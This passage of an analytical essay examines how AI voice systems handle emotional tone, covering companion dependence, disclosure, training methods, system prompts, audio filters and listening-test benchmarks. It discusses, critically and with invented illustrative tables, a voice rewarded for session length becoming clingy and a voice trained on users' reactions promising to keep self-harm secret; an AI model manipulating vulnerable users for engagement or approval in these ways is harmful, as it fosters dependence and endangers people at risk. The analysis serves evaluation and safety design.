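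In congressional testimony in November 2025, Wei (2025) said that AI companions can reduce loneliness at first, but that this benefit often declines and that heavy or prolonged use can make loneliness and dependence worse. Wei also cited a study in which 3 per cent of students reported that a companion had helped stop their suicidal thoughts, a small share but a very important one if they were right about the cause. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) argued that the traits that make companions comforting, including emotional mimicry, also make dependence more likely. If so, developers can't easily remove the risk without also reducing the comfort.

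Inzlicht and colleagues worried that people used to tireless sympathy might come to find their friends' more limited sympathy disappointing, and that unconditional empathy could encourage someone to exploit a partner. Both dangers seem greater with a voice. A caller who hears that a friend is tired at midnight learns something about the friend's needs, but gets no such hint from a synthetic voice that sounds as fresh in the third hour as in the first.

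The benefits are a good reason to allow kind voices, but they don't justify adding a tremble. To justify that, a developer would have to show that users gain something from signs of involuntary feeling that they wouldn't get from a gentle voice saying the same words, and the evidence from text can't show this.

### Whether disclosure changes the response

If people's comfort disappears when they learn that the speaker is a machine, it depended on a false belief, and Inzlicht and colleagues would call the product unethical. If the comfort remains, the product seems to pass their test. Users may have consented by knowingly accepting a pleasant fiction, but the voice may instead be affecting them without their consent, in a way that knowledge can't correct, just as an optical illusion persists after someone explains it.

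Bakir and McStay cite a 2024 study of US adults in which Cohn and colleagues found that humanlike cues in voice conversations with a language model led people to consider its information more accurate and less risky. That should worry anyone who relies on disclosure, because sounding human doesn't make information more accurate. However, the finding doesn't show how much a warning would reduce this effect.

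Inzlicht and colleagues came across the disclosure question by accident when ChatGPT, while sympathising with them, stated that it couldn't share feelings as humans do. They were impressed by its empathy anyway and wondered how much such disclaimers matter. But the four researchers already knew what ChatGPT was, so their reaction doesn't show how much a disclaimer would matter to a lonely user.

A useful experiment would vary both the disclosure and the voice. Some listeners would hear a clear disclosure and others a vague one. Within each group, some would hear a gentle voice and others the same words with sighs and catches in the voice. The experimenters would then ask separately whether listeners thought the speaker felt anything, whether they felt comforted, and whether they would follow its advice. If the clear disclosure changed what listeners believed about the speaker but not how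 readily they followed its advice, a rule requiring only disclosure would not achieve its most important purpose.

### What a voluntary standard can achieve

McStay has been fairly consistent about the limits of his own standard, and he doesn't claim that recommendations alone will restrain a company that profits from ignoring them. He told IEEE in 2024 that the standard could make a real difference because the law had "gaping holes", and that he wanted something better than a checklist of empty suggestions. *Emulated Empathy* (McStay, 2025) argues for combining soft law, which includes voluntary standards, with regulatory safeguards.

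On this view, the standard is mainly useful because other people can apply it. In Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*, written after the standard was published, McStay told regulators that they "do not have to invent the answer from scratch". *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* makes a similar case for research ethics committees, which need more detailed guidance than a statute usually gives. A committee can ask to hear a voice before a study begins, but a company that releases a product directly to the public may never go before one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes how some US states already refer to other voluntary AI frameworks in their laws, so such advice can gain legal weight.

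McStay has an obvious interest in the standard's success, but his claim is plausible for disclosure. A regulator could adopt the recommendation and check transcripts to see whether a voice interface disclosed that it was a machine. It would be much harder to enforce the principle that design should never blur performed care with felt care. Someone would have to decide whether a particular sigh blurred the two, and a company could reasonably ask which sounds it had to remove. Regulators and developers would find a short list of prohibited sounds, with recordings, easier to apply than the principle alone.

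## Building the rules into training, prompts and voice controls

A rule about tone has no effect until someone builds it into a system. Few people would dispute the rule "do not sound cheerful when a user discloses self-harm", but it is incomplete as an engineering instruction. It doesn't specify how the voice should sound instead, and it applies only if the system recognises the disclosure.

A reply can have the right words and still be spoken in the wrong tone. A synthesiser that takes its emotion from the text could easily say "glad" in a bright voice when reading "I'm really glad you told me. Are you safe right now?" A developer or operator can prevent this at six points, from the recording studio to the finished audio.

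### Recorded voices and labelled speech

The first is the choice and direction of a voice actor, whose recordings determine how the voice sounds by default and which tones it can produce well. To build in the rule, a director would have the actor record replies to disclosures in a low, steady tone. This fails if nobody thinks to record them. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, gave a Korean synthesiser its conversational style with 18 hours of one woman's side of calls between managers and customers. Recordings like these suit a billing line but probably include few replies to anyone in danger.

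Newer systems leave less for a director to do. Cowen writes in *Introducing EVI 3* that Hume AI stopped relying on small, curated datasets for individual speakers and built one model to cover the full range of human voices. According to Marketplace (2024), the company trained its empathic AI on podcasts, other media and recordings from its own psychology experiments. Hume AI also advertises that operators can clone a person's voice, language and speaking style from less than 30 seconds of audio. A voice cloned from an upbeat advertisement may keep the upbeat tone.

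The rules can also be built into labelled training speech, which pairs a user's recording with a suitable spoken reply for the model to imitate. For *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) made 100 hours of such pairs. A language model wrote each reply and chose its style, a synthesiser spoke it, and people kept the expressive ones. Training on these pairs raised the score of Kimi-Audio, an open speech model, from 2.35 to 3.96 out of 5 on a test of suitable words and tone. But on one of the two sets of real recordings, the trained model scored 3.31, slightly below a simple pipeline that ignored the user's tone (3.41). Most of the training examples were synthetic, and real distress may sound different.

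The labels can also be too crude. Yang and colleagues found that phrases such as "reassuring" or "apologetic", which name an attitude towards the listener, described a reply's tone better than emotion categories did. A labeller who can choose only happy, sad, angry or neutral has no good label for the right reply to a disclosure. A model trained on replies labelled "sad" might answer in a despairing voice.

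### Preference training on audio

Preference training, the third place, teaches by comparison. Listeners hear two recordings of a reply and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) gives the usual reward:

reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β [log π(*y* | *x*) − log π₀(*y* | *x*)]

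Here *x* is the input, *y* is the spoken reply and *r* is the reward model's score. π is the probability of that reply under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy made before training. The second term penalizes making a reply much more likely than it was before, so the model is less likely to lose ordinary speech as it is trained for a high score. A larger β makes the penalty stronger.

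Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from the pairs themselves. With *y*⁺ as the chosen recording and *y*⁻ as the rejected one, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β [log (π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log (π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*))])

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose listeners choose the gentle reading over the cheerful one, and β is 0.5. At the start the bracket equals 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Once the gentle reading is twice as likely as before and the cheerful one half as likely, the bracket equals log 4, σ gives 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41.

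What the model learns depends on how the pairs are chosen. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pairs of recordings with identical words. The recording whose emotion is closest to a human reference wins, the one furthest from it loses, and pairs that differ too little are dropped. This isolates delivery well, provided the human reference sounded right. *JoyVoice* (2025) instead uses automatic transcription, so a recording wins if it has no transcription errors and loses if it has any. This rule would favor a clear, cheerful reply to a painful disclosure over a gentle one in which a blurred syllable caused a transcription error.

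Shin and colleagues trained their synthesiser with rewards for clarity but not tone, favouring speech that was easy to transcribe and to which the model assigned a high probability. The error rate fell from 2.9 to 2.2 per cent, but the pitch flattened, and listeners ranked the result last of nine systems. Adding a reward for resembling the target speaker raised the error rate to 43 per cent, partly because many recordings failed to stop.

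They then tried DPO with 200 new human-judged pairs in each of three rounds. After the second round, listeners ranked the model highest of all, and its error rate was 3.6 per cent. But the models from the first and third rounds ranked below the starting model, and the rankings rest on 596 votes from 27 people. The evidence that a few hundred pairs reliably fix the problem is therefore weaker than the evidence that clarity is a bad substitute for tone.

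### Adding session length to the reward

Human preferences can still produce a bad voice if a company combines them with a commercial target. Suppose a companionship app adds session length to the reward:

reward = listener preference + 0.02 × minutes

Listener preference is the share of raters who prefer a recording to a neutral one. Each row of this invented example uses the same words.

| Delivery of the reply | Listener preference | Average minutes | Reward |
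|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle and steady | 0.80 | 6 | 0.92 |
| Clingy, with a pleading note | 0.70 | 16 | 1.02 |
| Cheerful | 0.10 | 2 | 0.14 |

Listeners prefer the gentle voice, but its calls are ten minutes shorter than the clingy voice's, partly because some users hang up to call a friend or a crisis line. If the training reward gives each minute of call time a weight above 0.01, the clingy voice gets a higher reward than the gentle one.

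The penalty for departing from the original model slows the shift towards the clingy voice but doesn't prevent it. In theory, training ends with each delivery's original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled. With β at 0.05, the clingy voice's reward lead of 0.10 multiplies its odds relative to the gentle voice by about 7.4. If the original model sounded gentle 95 per cent of the time and clingy 5 per cent, the trained model would sound clingy about 28 per cent of the time.

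The cheerful delivery almost never wins. An auditor who checked only the written rule would find full compliance and might credit the training for it. The rule therefore works only alongside the Hume Initiative's ban on optimising for engagement.

### Training for a suitable tone

Yang and colleagues tried rewarding suitability directly. They built an automatic judge that describes the words and the tone separately, then rates how well the reply fits the user. They trained a faster reward model on the judge's scores and used it to train Kimi-Audio further. The average score rose from 3.96 to 4.38, and the weak result on real recordings rose from 3.31 to 3.93. With this extra step, 20 hours of labelled pairs did better than 100 hours without it. Five hours were too few because the model produced too few good replies to learn from.

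The judge that scored the final test had the same design as the one used to train the model, so some of the gain may reflect biases in how that design scores responses. Yang and colleagues report that human ratings supported the result, which makes this less worrying.

*EchoChat* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write out what the user feels, what the user needs and how to respond before it speaks. A language model grades each step, and later steps earn nothing if an earlier one falls below a threshold. A model that mistook a disclosure for a joke would get no credit for a sensible plan based on that mistake. A second reward model grades the spoken reply, with up to 5 points for its words and a pass or fail for its tone. This reward model was trained partly on replies spoken in deliberately mismatched tones, which comes close to implementing the rule directly.

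The reasoning counts for half of the total reward, the spoken reply for 40 per cent and correct formatting for the rest. If words and tone shared the 40 per cent equally, a response that was perfect except for an inappropriately cheerful voice would still earn 0.8 out of 1. The tone grade also depends on whether the voice "matches the user's state". A grader could interpret that as calling for emotional mimicry, such as answering a despairing user in a despairing voice. Wang and colleagues report the best results so far in recognising emotion, reasoning and responding, but on a benchmark they built themselves.

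A single number may be a poor guide. *SDiaReward* (2026) presents a reward model that learned a general measure of relative expressiveness, but more expression is not always better after a disclosure. *Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy* (2026) argues that a simple score can't capture whether empathy is appropriate. Its model alternates between writing parts of the reply and reflecting in writing on their empathy. Developers can read those reflections, but a good reflection doesn't guarantee that the next words will sound right.

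### System prompts and long conversations

An operator that can't retrain the model can write the rule into the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each call. The prompt is quick and easy to change, but the model may follow the rule less reliably as the conversation continues.

In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) told five speech models to keep to one speaking style and scored four replies in each conversation. When told to sound sad, GPT-4o did so 26.7 percentage points less often in the second to fourth replies than in the first. For GPT-4o mini, the drop was 65.3 points. Both models could still state the instruction correctly every time they were asked. When GPT-4o mini had to restate the instruction before each reply, the drop shrank to 30.3 points.

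Two other findings suggest that models may not follow the self-harm rule reliably. Models followed style instructions less well when they came from the system prompt, where operators normally put them, than when they came from the user. With the system prompt, GPT-4o followed the instruction to sound sad about 30 points less often, even in its first reply. Most of the models also tended to sound happy or neutral by default. People often disclose self-harm late in a conversation, when the instruction may be weakest. Lin and colleagues tested 2025 models with styles meant to last the whole conversation. A newer model with a rule for one situation might do better, but an operator should check this with long calls.

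A voice can also change without any instruction. For *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) ran 38 scripted conversations with OpenAI's gpt-realtime under a neutral prompt. In the seventh and last turn, the scripted user asked the model to be a therapist or a constant presence. The model's last reply was about 4.5 seconds shorter than its first three, slightly faster, lower in pitch and quieter. Kim and colleagues interpret all of these changes as a loss of warmth. That seems right for the speed, but people also lower their voices to be gentle. Operators could not have corrected the change directly because the model had no setting for pitch or pace in a particular turn.

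One remedy is to have a separate program monitor the transcript and, after a disclosure, repeat the instruction to speak quietly and steadily. Cowen writes that EVI 3 can take in added context even while speaking. The remedy works only if the program detects the disclosure, which may contain no obvious keyword, as in "I did it again last night."

Slow, gentle speech also takes time. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) lists what a protective reply may need to do, including acknowledging feelings, naming the risk and giving a clear directive. It suggests that a model may have to drop some of these when it answers aloud, because a listener can't skim. An operator who asks for a gentle opening should make sure that the reply still includes the question about safety.

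### Style tags

An operator using a chain of separate models can send the synthesiser a style instruction or tag with each reply. Hume AI's synthesiser, Octave, accepts "acting instructions" such as whisper or shout, according to Contrary Research. Lin and colleagues tested a chain that repeated the emotional style with every reply, and its performance fell by no more than 3 points over the conversation. This is a good reason to use tags for long calls.

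In the typical failure, the text is safe but the tag is wrong. For example, the language model writes "I'm really glad you told me" and tags it "cheerful", either because of the word "glad" or because that is the operator's default tag. The reply passes a text-only safety check, but a short program could replace "cheerful" with "gentle" whenever the system has flagged a disclosure. Neither the check nor the program would detect a synthesiser that failed to apply the tag.

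Style commands also work with some speech-to-speech models. Hume AI gives "whisper anxiously" as an example for EVI 3 and lets an external language model control the words. Two companies may then share responsibility for a single sentence, and the language model's supplier could show that the text was safe even though the user heard it in a frightened whisper.

### A filter on the finished audio

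A final filter can apply the rule before the user hears the reply. It takes in the audio and a flag for the disclosure, and it blocks the reply if the voice sounds cheerful. Unlike a check on tags, it checks the audio itself.

Its weakness is the classifier. The best emotion classifier that Lin and colleagues tested agreed only moderately with human listeners, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yang and colleagues found that general audio models often inferred tone from the words, so a filter built on one might rate "I'm really glad you told me" as kind no matter how brightly the voice said it. *SDiaReward* reports that absolute scores shifted between types of recording, so a fixed pass mark could be strict for one kind of call and lax for another.

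The filter also needs a fallback for when it blocks a reply, because silence after a disclosure could be worse than a slightly bright voice. A chain can synthesise the sentence again with a plainer tag, but this adds a pause. If a speech-to-speech model has already started speaking, the filter can only interrupt it. A gentle recorded reply that people have approved in advance is probably the safest substitute.

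### Reinforcement learning from human expression

Hume AI uses a method it calls reinforcement learning from human expression. Contrary Research describes it as honing outputs "based on the preferred qualities of any human voice", and Cowen describes the training of EVI 3 in nearly the same words. Neither description specifies whose preferences are used. They could be those of paid raters comparing recordings or of users during a call.

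Hume AI had earlier been more explicit about users, advertising that its first EVI, announced in March 2024 (Dataconomy, 2024), "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". If the company meant this literally, the user's emotional response was part of the reward.

Training a voice to make users happy can be read as following emotional primacy, the Hume Initiative's ban on using emotion as a means to another end. The user's happiness is the goal, not a way to sell or advertise something. In Anthropic's *Customer story*, Cowen said he wanted AI to hear what frustrates and confuses people and learn their preferences from it. A system trained this way might learn the self-harm rule without being given it. If users sounded hurt whenever the voice answered a disclosure cheerfully, training would make that tone less likely.

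On the other reading, the method breaches the ban because training measures the user's reaction, which is not the same as the wellbeing that the principle protects. Suppose a user asks the voice to keep their self-harm secret. A tender promise to tell no one would make the user sound relieved, while a suggestion to call someone tonight might make them sigh. Training on the next few seconds of the user's voice would therefore favour the promise. The algorithm would have learned to produce relief in order to raise a score that the company uses to sell the product.

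*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a text system with a reward of this kind. A simulated user reacts to each possible reply, and the reply earns +1 for a positive emotion, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one. In the secrecy example, the promise might earn +1 and the suggestion −1, regardless of what happens the following day.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that training usually assumes people's preferences are stable and form outside the interaction, whereas a long relationship with an AI system can change them. Better measurement of users' reactions would not solve this problem, because a voice could raise its score either by suiting the user better or by making the user more dependent on its comfort, and the user would sound satisfied in both cases.

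The first reading fits the stated goal better, but the danger raised in the second is real. That danger depends largely on how long after the call the company measures happiness, and on whether an operator can add its own goals. Hume AI put its claim under the heading "Aligned with your application" and also offered custom models that predict "the outcomes that matter to you". USV describes tools for adapting the company's expression models to "drive specific metrics in any application". A customer could choose recovery from depression as its metric, or minutes per session. Hume AI restricts that choice through its terms of use, not through the training method.

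### What the advertised results measure

Hume AI's partners mostly advertise results about usage. Aegis Ventures advertises higher engagement for coaching calls, based on twice as many daily active users as text-based systems, but this comparison doesn't show what the emotional tone contributed. Aegis is also far from independent of Hume AI, as Contrary Research lists one of Aegis's managing partners as Hume AI's finance chief and a board member.

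Anthropic, whose language models work with EVI, reports more than a million conversations, with an average length of three minutes and many calls of over half an hour, although its total of nearly two million minutes implies an average below two. It presents these figures as evidence of "remarkable adoption and engagement". It also says that Hume AI encourages customers to look at users' wellbeing and tracks how conversations affect users over time, but Anthropic publishes no wellbeing results with these figures.

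Some of the customer results in Contrary Research's profile are closer to what users want. Vonova, which builds support agents, reportedly resolved 20 per cent more cases, and hpy, which makes software for therapists, increased follow-through on therapeutic tasks by 70 per cent. The second result is the most encouraging because clients who complete their exercises may well feel better, but the profile doesn't describe a control group.

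An operator can also select for engagement without training the model, by trying several voice settings and keeping the one with the most daily users. A ban on engagement rewards therefore has to cover experiments with prompts and voices as well.

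## Testing how the voice sounds

Choosing a voice by whether its tone suits the conversation is harder for an operator than choosing one by its number of daily users, because someone has to listen. To test the rule "do not sound cheerful when a user discloses self-harm", the tester must first choose the disclosures, the replies, the listeners and the question the listeners will answer.

### Turning a rule into a listening test

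The tester starts with situations where the rule applies and the voice might fail. For the self-harm rule, these could include an open disclosure, a hint such as "I did it again last night", a disclosure made as a joke, and one from a caller who sounds calm. A test with only open disclosures would make the system look better than it is, since those are the easiest to detect.

The tester then keeps the words the same and varies the delivery. Listeners hear what the user said, followed by the reply in a bright or a gentle voice, and rate from 1 to 5 how well the tone suits the situation. The tester should also play the same reply after a user shares good news, as in this invented example.

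| Delivery of "I'm really glad you told me" | After "I got the job" | After a disclosure of self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Gentle | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The ranking of the voices reverses between the two columns, so listeners are judging how well each voice fits the situation rather than simply preferring one voice. Asking them about naturalness might not reveal a poor fit, because both recordings may sound perfectly human.

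This design is harder to use with speech-to-speech models because they generate their own wording. The tester can play the same caller recordings to each model, collect several replies to each recording, and have one group of people rate the audio while another rates only the transcripts. A reply that scores 4.5 as text and 2 as audio probably has a delivery problem.

The choice of listeners also affects the result. Someone who has lost a parent may hear a condolence differently from someone who hasn't, and people who have harmed themselves are the best judges of replies to a disclosure of self-harm. But hearing dozens of these clips could distress them, so the tester should warn them beforehand, keep sessions short and let them stop without losing their payment.

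An average rating can hide the failures that the rule is about. If 195 clips score 4.8 and five score 1, the average is still 4.7. A tester who cares about those five should also report the share of clips that score below a fixed mark.

In a paired comparison, listeners hear two deliveries and choose the more suitable one. This avoids the problem of people using rating scales differently, and it picks up small differences between deliveries. It works well for choosing between two voices, but it is a poor way to certify either one, because it always produces a winner, even when both are wrong for the situation.

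Agreement between listeners needs care when failures are rare. Suppose two listeners each flag 10 of 100 clips as unsuitable, and only five clips are on both lists. They agree about 90 clips, which sounds impressive, but they would agree about 82 on average if they had flagged clips at random. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The listeners disagreed about 10 of the 15 clips that at least one of them flagged. More listeners per clip would give a steadier result, but some disagreement is informative. If a third of listeners find a small laugh hurtful, a third of callers might too. The tester should therefore decide before the test how many objections fail a clip.

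### What 200 clips can establish

Suppose listeners find 5 unsuitable clips in 200, a failure rate of 2.5 per cent. Another 200 clips from the same voice might contain two failures or nine. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.025), *n* is the number of clips (200), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval runs from about 1.1 to 5.7 per cent. For a service that gives 10,000 sensitive replies a month, that means about 110 to 570 unsuitable ones.

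A small test can reveal a bad voice, but even a perfect result doesn't establish that failures are rare. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate simplifies to *z*² / (*n* + *z*²), which is 1.9 per cent for 200 clips. To bring it below 0.1 per cent, or one reply in 1,000, the tester would need more than 3,800 clips without a failure. With three listeners per clip, that means over 11,000 judgments for one rule and one voice.

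The calculation also assumes that the clips are independent and resemble real calls. Twenty recordings of each of 10 situations aren't independent, because a voice that mishandles one situation may fail all 20 times. They also don't show how the voice would handle other situations, so adding situations is usually more useful than adding recordings. Developers can find more problems by choosing conversations likely to provoke failures, but the resulting failure rate no longer describes ordinary calls.

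### Real World VoiceEQ

Hume AI, which sells voices, also runs what it calls one of the largest human evaluations of voice AI. Its announcement, *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), hosted on Hugging Face, cites 785,000 ratings of text-to-speech and 48,000 of speech-to-speech. The technical report, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), has 14 authors, all from Hume AI's research group.

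Hume AI recruited paid listeners in the United States, Britain and Canada whose main language was English, and used native speakers of other languages for some tests. Listeners wore headphones, heard up to ten clips per session and didn't know which system had produced them. At least three people rated each clip. The table shows mean ratings on the dimensions closest to emotional delivery, and higher is better.

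| Dimension | What listeners judged | Leading system |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness (text-to-speech) | Whether the delivery conveys the intended emotion, emphasis or sarcasm | Gemini 3.1 Flash, 3.64 |
| Acting and role fit (text-to-speech) | Whether the voice suits a role such as narrator or comedian | Gemini 3.1 Flash, 3.97 |
| Emotion understanding (speech-to-speech) | Whether the reply is appropriate when the caller's tone is ambiguous | Inworld's chain with GPT-4o, 3.36 |
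| Emotion alignment (speech-to-speech) | Whether the system notices that a hesitant or frightened "yes" isn't a plain yes | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 3.76 |
| Expressivity robustness (speech-to-speech) | Whether the system copes with a bad line, reassures an urgent caller and satisfies a hostile one | Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, 4.02 |
| Problem redirection (speech-to-speech) | Whether it acts decisively, keeps its composure and returns to the problem | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 3.77 |
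| Voice naturalness (speech-to-speech) | Whether the voice still sounds natural on those difficult calls | Deepgram's chain with GPT-4o mini, 4.27 |

The remaining text-to-speech dimensions cover clean audio, a consistent speaker, correct pronunciation across languages, accurate reading of things such as drug names, and stability over long passages. No synthesiser reached the top five on all seven dimensions. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 came close to the leader on emotion alignment but missed the top five for naturalness, so a system can handle a caller well in a voice that people find less natural.

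None of these dimensions separately measures whether a tone suits a sensitive conversation. Expressiveness scores mostly measure whether the synthesiser produces the emotion the tester asked for, so a voice told to sound delighted while announcing a death would score well if it sounded delighted. One of the expressiveness tests gives no instruction, so the synthesiser has to infer the emotion from the text. This is closer to testing suitability, but the right tone for a reply is often different from the emotion in its words. For example, "You must be terrified" calls for a steady voice.

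Among the speech-to-speech tests, the closest to a test of emotional delivery is reassuring an urgent caller. Listeners judged the whole reply, so good words could make up for a poor tone, and the separate question about the voice covered only naturalness. The published dimensions don't include bereavement, self-harm or mental health. A developer could therefore rank first on every measure and still not know whether its voice sounds cheerful after a user discloses one of these.

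The 48,053 speech-to-speech ratings also cover a narrow range of situations. They rate 1,143 replies to only 50 scenarios, and the hostile, urgent and bad-line calls together use 14 recorded prompts. Many ratings of the same reply show precisely how people hear that reply, but not how the system would handle other callers. The paper also reports averages rather than failure rates, and Ayllon and colleagues caution that the margins printed beside the speech-to-speech scores aren't confidence intervals.

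### Whether the systems used the caller's tone

The paper's most informative experiment tested whether the systems used the caller's tone of voice. Ayllon and colleagues gave each of 15 systems either the caller's audio or only a transcript of the same words, then had people rate the replies. A system that uses tone should get higher ratings with the audio.

On nine naturalistic scenarios, four systems did better with audio, ten did worse and one was unchanged. On ten scripted scenarios, ten systems did better with audio and five did worse. The effect of audio reversed between the two sets for nine systems. GPT-Realtime-2 gained 0.17 points from audio on both sets, while the three Gemini systems gained almost nothing on either.

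This makes the emotion scores harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live led on emotion alignment, yet hearing the caller barely improved its replies, so it may have inferred most of what it needed from the words. A chain of separate models led on emotion understanding, although such a chain can lose the caller's tone at transcription. With so few scenarios, the changes of direction could be partly due to chance. But a high score on an emotion test isn't enough to show that a voice system responds to emotion in the voice.

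The scripted result is probably less realistic. An actor who says "yes" in a frightened voice gives the model a much clearer signal than a nervous customer would, and the systems gained more from audio on the scripted set. An operator that wants to know whether its own system detects distress should run the comparison on recordings of real callers, with their consent.

### Other tests of expressive speech

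Askable Labs, which belongs to a company with a research interview platform, built its VOICE-H benchmark using 100 quotes from more than 40,000 real interviews. The quotes were on topics that tended to bring out emotion, and Askable Labs had synthesisers speak the same words. Participants rated naturalness, accuracy, emotion or tone, and overall quality, and explained their ratings. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI voices beat humans on emotion in Askable benchmark* that 300 people made nearly 4,500 blind comparisons between nine synthesisers and the original speakers, and that they cared more about emotional fit than about whether a voice sounded human.

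That finding supports asking about fit separately from naturalness. It also weakens the case for treating a human recording as the right answer, as some of the training methods in the previous section do. People describing a painful experience in an interview may speak flatly, and a listener who hears only the clip may prefer a synthetic voice that expresses the emotion more openly. But VOICE-H uses people's accounts of their own experiences, so it can't test the different tone an assistant needs when replying to them.

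Researchers outside Hume AI have built several automated or smaller benchmarks. Ayllon and colleagues list InstructTTSEval, EmergentTTS-Eval and SpeechParaling-Bench, which test skills such as following style instructions, role-play, prosody and pronunciation. S2S-Arena tests how well speech-to-speech models follow instructions about delivery. These benchmarks are useful to a developer that already knows what tone it wants, but they don't test whether that tone is the right one.

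Among academic projects, ParaS2S and EchoChat come closest to testing suitability, because both grade how well a spoken reply fits the user. Before anyone recruits listeners for a benchmark on sensitive conversations, the people who write the rules would have to decide whether a despairing caller should hear a despairing voice or a steady one.

### Audio judges

An audio judge, such as the one used in EmergentTTS-Eval, is a model that rates recordings in place of a human listener. This is useful when testing a single rule requires 3,800 clips. However, the judge has to detect what people hear, and the evidence that it does is mixed.

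Ayllon and colleagues compared seven judges with human raters on synthetic speech, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank everything the same way and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Agreement was highest where a judge could check a definite answer, such as whether a voice had read a number correctly. For expression, the average correlation was 0.47. It fell to 0.25 when the researchers removed tests in which the text or an explicit instruction revealed the intended emotion.

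Relying on the words instead of the voice is a serious weakness in a judge used to test rules on emotional delivery. The words "I'm so sorry for your loss" strongly suggest sympathy, so a judge may rate even a bright reading as kind. Yang and colleagues found that general audio models also rely on the words in this way. A tester can easily check for this by playing the judge the same sentence in a gentle voice and a bright one. If the two scores barely differ, the judge is relying mostly on the words.

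Judges are much better at comparing two clips than at naming the emotion in one. In another experiment, Ayllon and colleagues tested models on human-labelled recordings. The best model picked the right emotion from 48 labels only 22.7 per cent of the time, partly because many of the labels are similar. When the models had to decide which of two clips expressed an emotion more strongly, the best was right 88.5 per cent of the time. An operator could therefore ask a judge whether a new reply sounds more cheerful than a gentle recording that people have already approved.

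Some of the weaker models dropped to around chance when comparing two clips in a single file, separated by a beep. Language models that grade pairs of texts often favour the first answer or the longer one, so testers should run each pair of clips in both orders and keep the recordings similar in length.

A flawed judge can still help if people check the replies it flags and a random sample of the rest, which lets the operator estimate how many failures it missed. Suppose a judge screens 100,000 replies and flags 3,000, and listeners confirm that 900 of those are unsuitable. The operator might report a failure rate of 0.9 per cent. But if listeners also check 1,000 of the unflagged replies at random and find four bad ones, the judge has probably missed nearly 400 more, which raises the estimate to about 1.3 per cent. With only four bad replies in the sample, the Wilson interval for the number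 missed runs from roughly 150 to 1,000.

### Hume AI's Audio Decision model

In November 2026 Hume AI began selling a model called Audio Decision. According to Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026), which reprint the company's announcements, the model takes a recording and a question and predicts what share of human listeners would choose each answer. In one of Hume AI's examples, it predicted that 63 per cent of listeners would rate a clip's quality "bad" and 29 per cent would rate it "poor". Of the eight people who rated the clip, six chose "bad" and two chose "poor".

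Predicting the spread of answers is an advantage for questions of tone, because an average rating of 3 could mean that everyone found a voice mediocre, or that half found it comforting and half found it creepy. A judge that returns only one number can't distinguish these cases, which call for different decisions.

All the published results come from the vendor, Hume AI. It ran Audio Decision and ten other models on four public sets of human ratings and reported that Audio Decision came first on all four. It also compared the model with individual people on a set of paired clips rated for naturalness. One listener picked the majority's choice 56.7 per cent of the time, and the model did so 68.6 per cent of the time.

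Beating one listener is fairly easy, because individuals have quirks that averaging smooths out. Hume AI also calculated that matching its model would take about 2.0 people on a set of speech-quality ratings and 1.7 on a set covering production quality and enjoyment. On two other sets, the model did better than the largest panels available, of four and five people. Hume AI used at least three listeners per clip in Real World VoiceEQ, and on the first two sets, a panel of that size would on average have been more reliable than the model.

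The accuracy of the model's confidence scores also matters, because an operator may want people to review only the uncertain cases. On Hume AI's internal test, the crowd agreed with the model 74 per cent of the time when the model's confidence was 75 per cent, and the average gap between confidence and agreement was only 0.010. The gap was about 0.11 on the two public sets that Hume AI says it used only for evaluation, and about 0.04 on the other two, where it says only that it excluded the test files from training. The confidence scores therefore seem less reliable on unfamiliar material, and calls about self-harm may well be unfamiliar.

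The four human-preference sets cover audio quality, naturalness, usefulness, enjoyment and the complexity of a production, but none measures whether a tone suits a sensitive situation. A customer can ask Audio Decision almost anything, including how patient an agent sounds, but Hume AI publishes no accuracy figures for questions such as "Does this voice sound too cheerful for what the caller has just said?" Hume AI sensibly advises customers to validate their evaluations against representative human ratings, and in doing so acknowledges that the benchmark scores aren't enough on their own.

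Screening 100,000 replies with one question each would cost about $28, at $0.28 per 1,000 questions, so cost is no longer a good reason to test only transcripts. The product doesn't yet accept two clips at once, so customers can't use it for the paired comparisons that suit audio judges best, or to repeat Hume AI's own results on paired clips.

Hume AI's Expression API, released in October 2026, scores a voice on 414 emotion tags. A program could use it to find replies that sound amused after a user discloses something. In a statement reproduced by Releasebot, the company says the emotion-labelled training data was mostly performed speech. Batliner and colleagues warned against relying on acted speech. This could be less of a problem for checking replies than for reading users' emotions, because a synthetic voice may sound more like an actor than a tired caller does.

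### When one company sells the voice and the test

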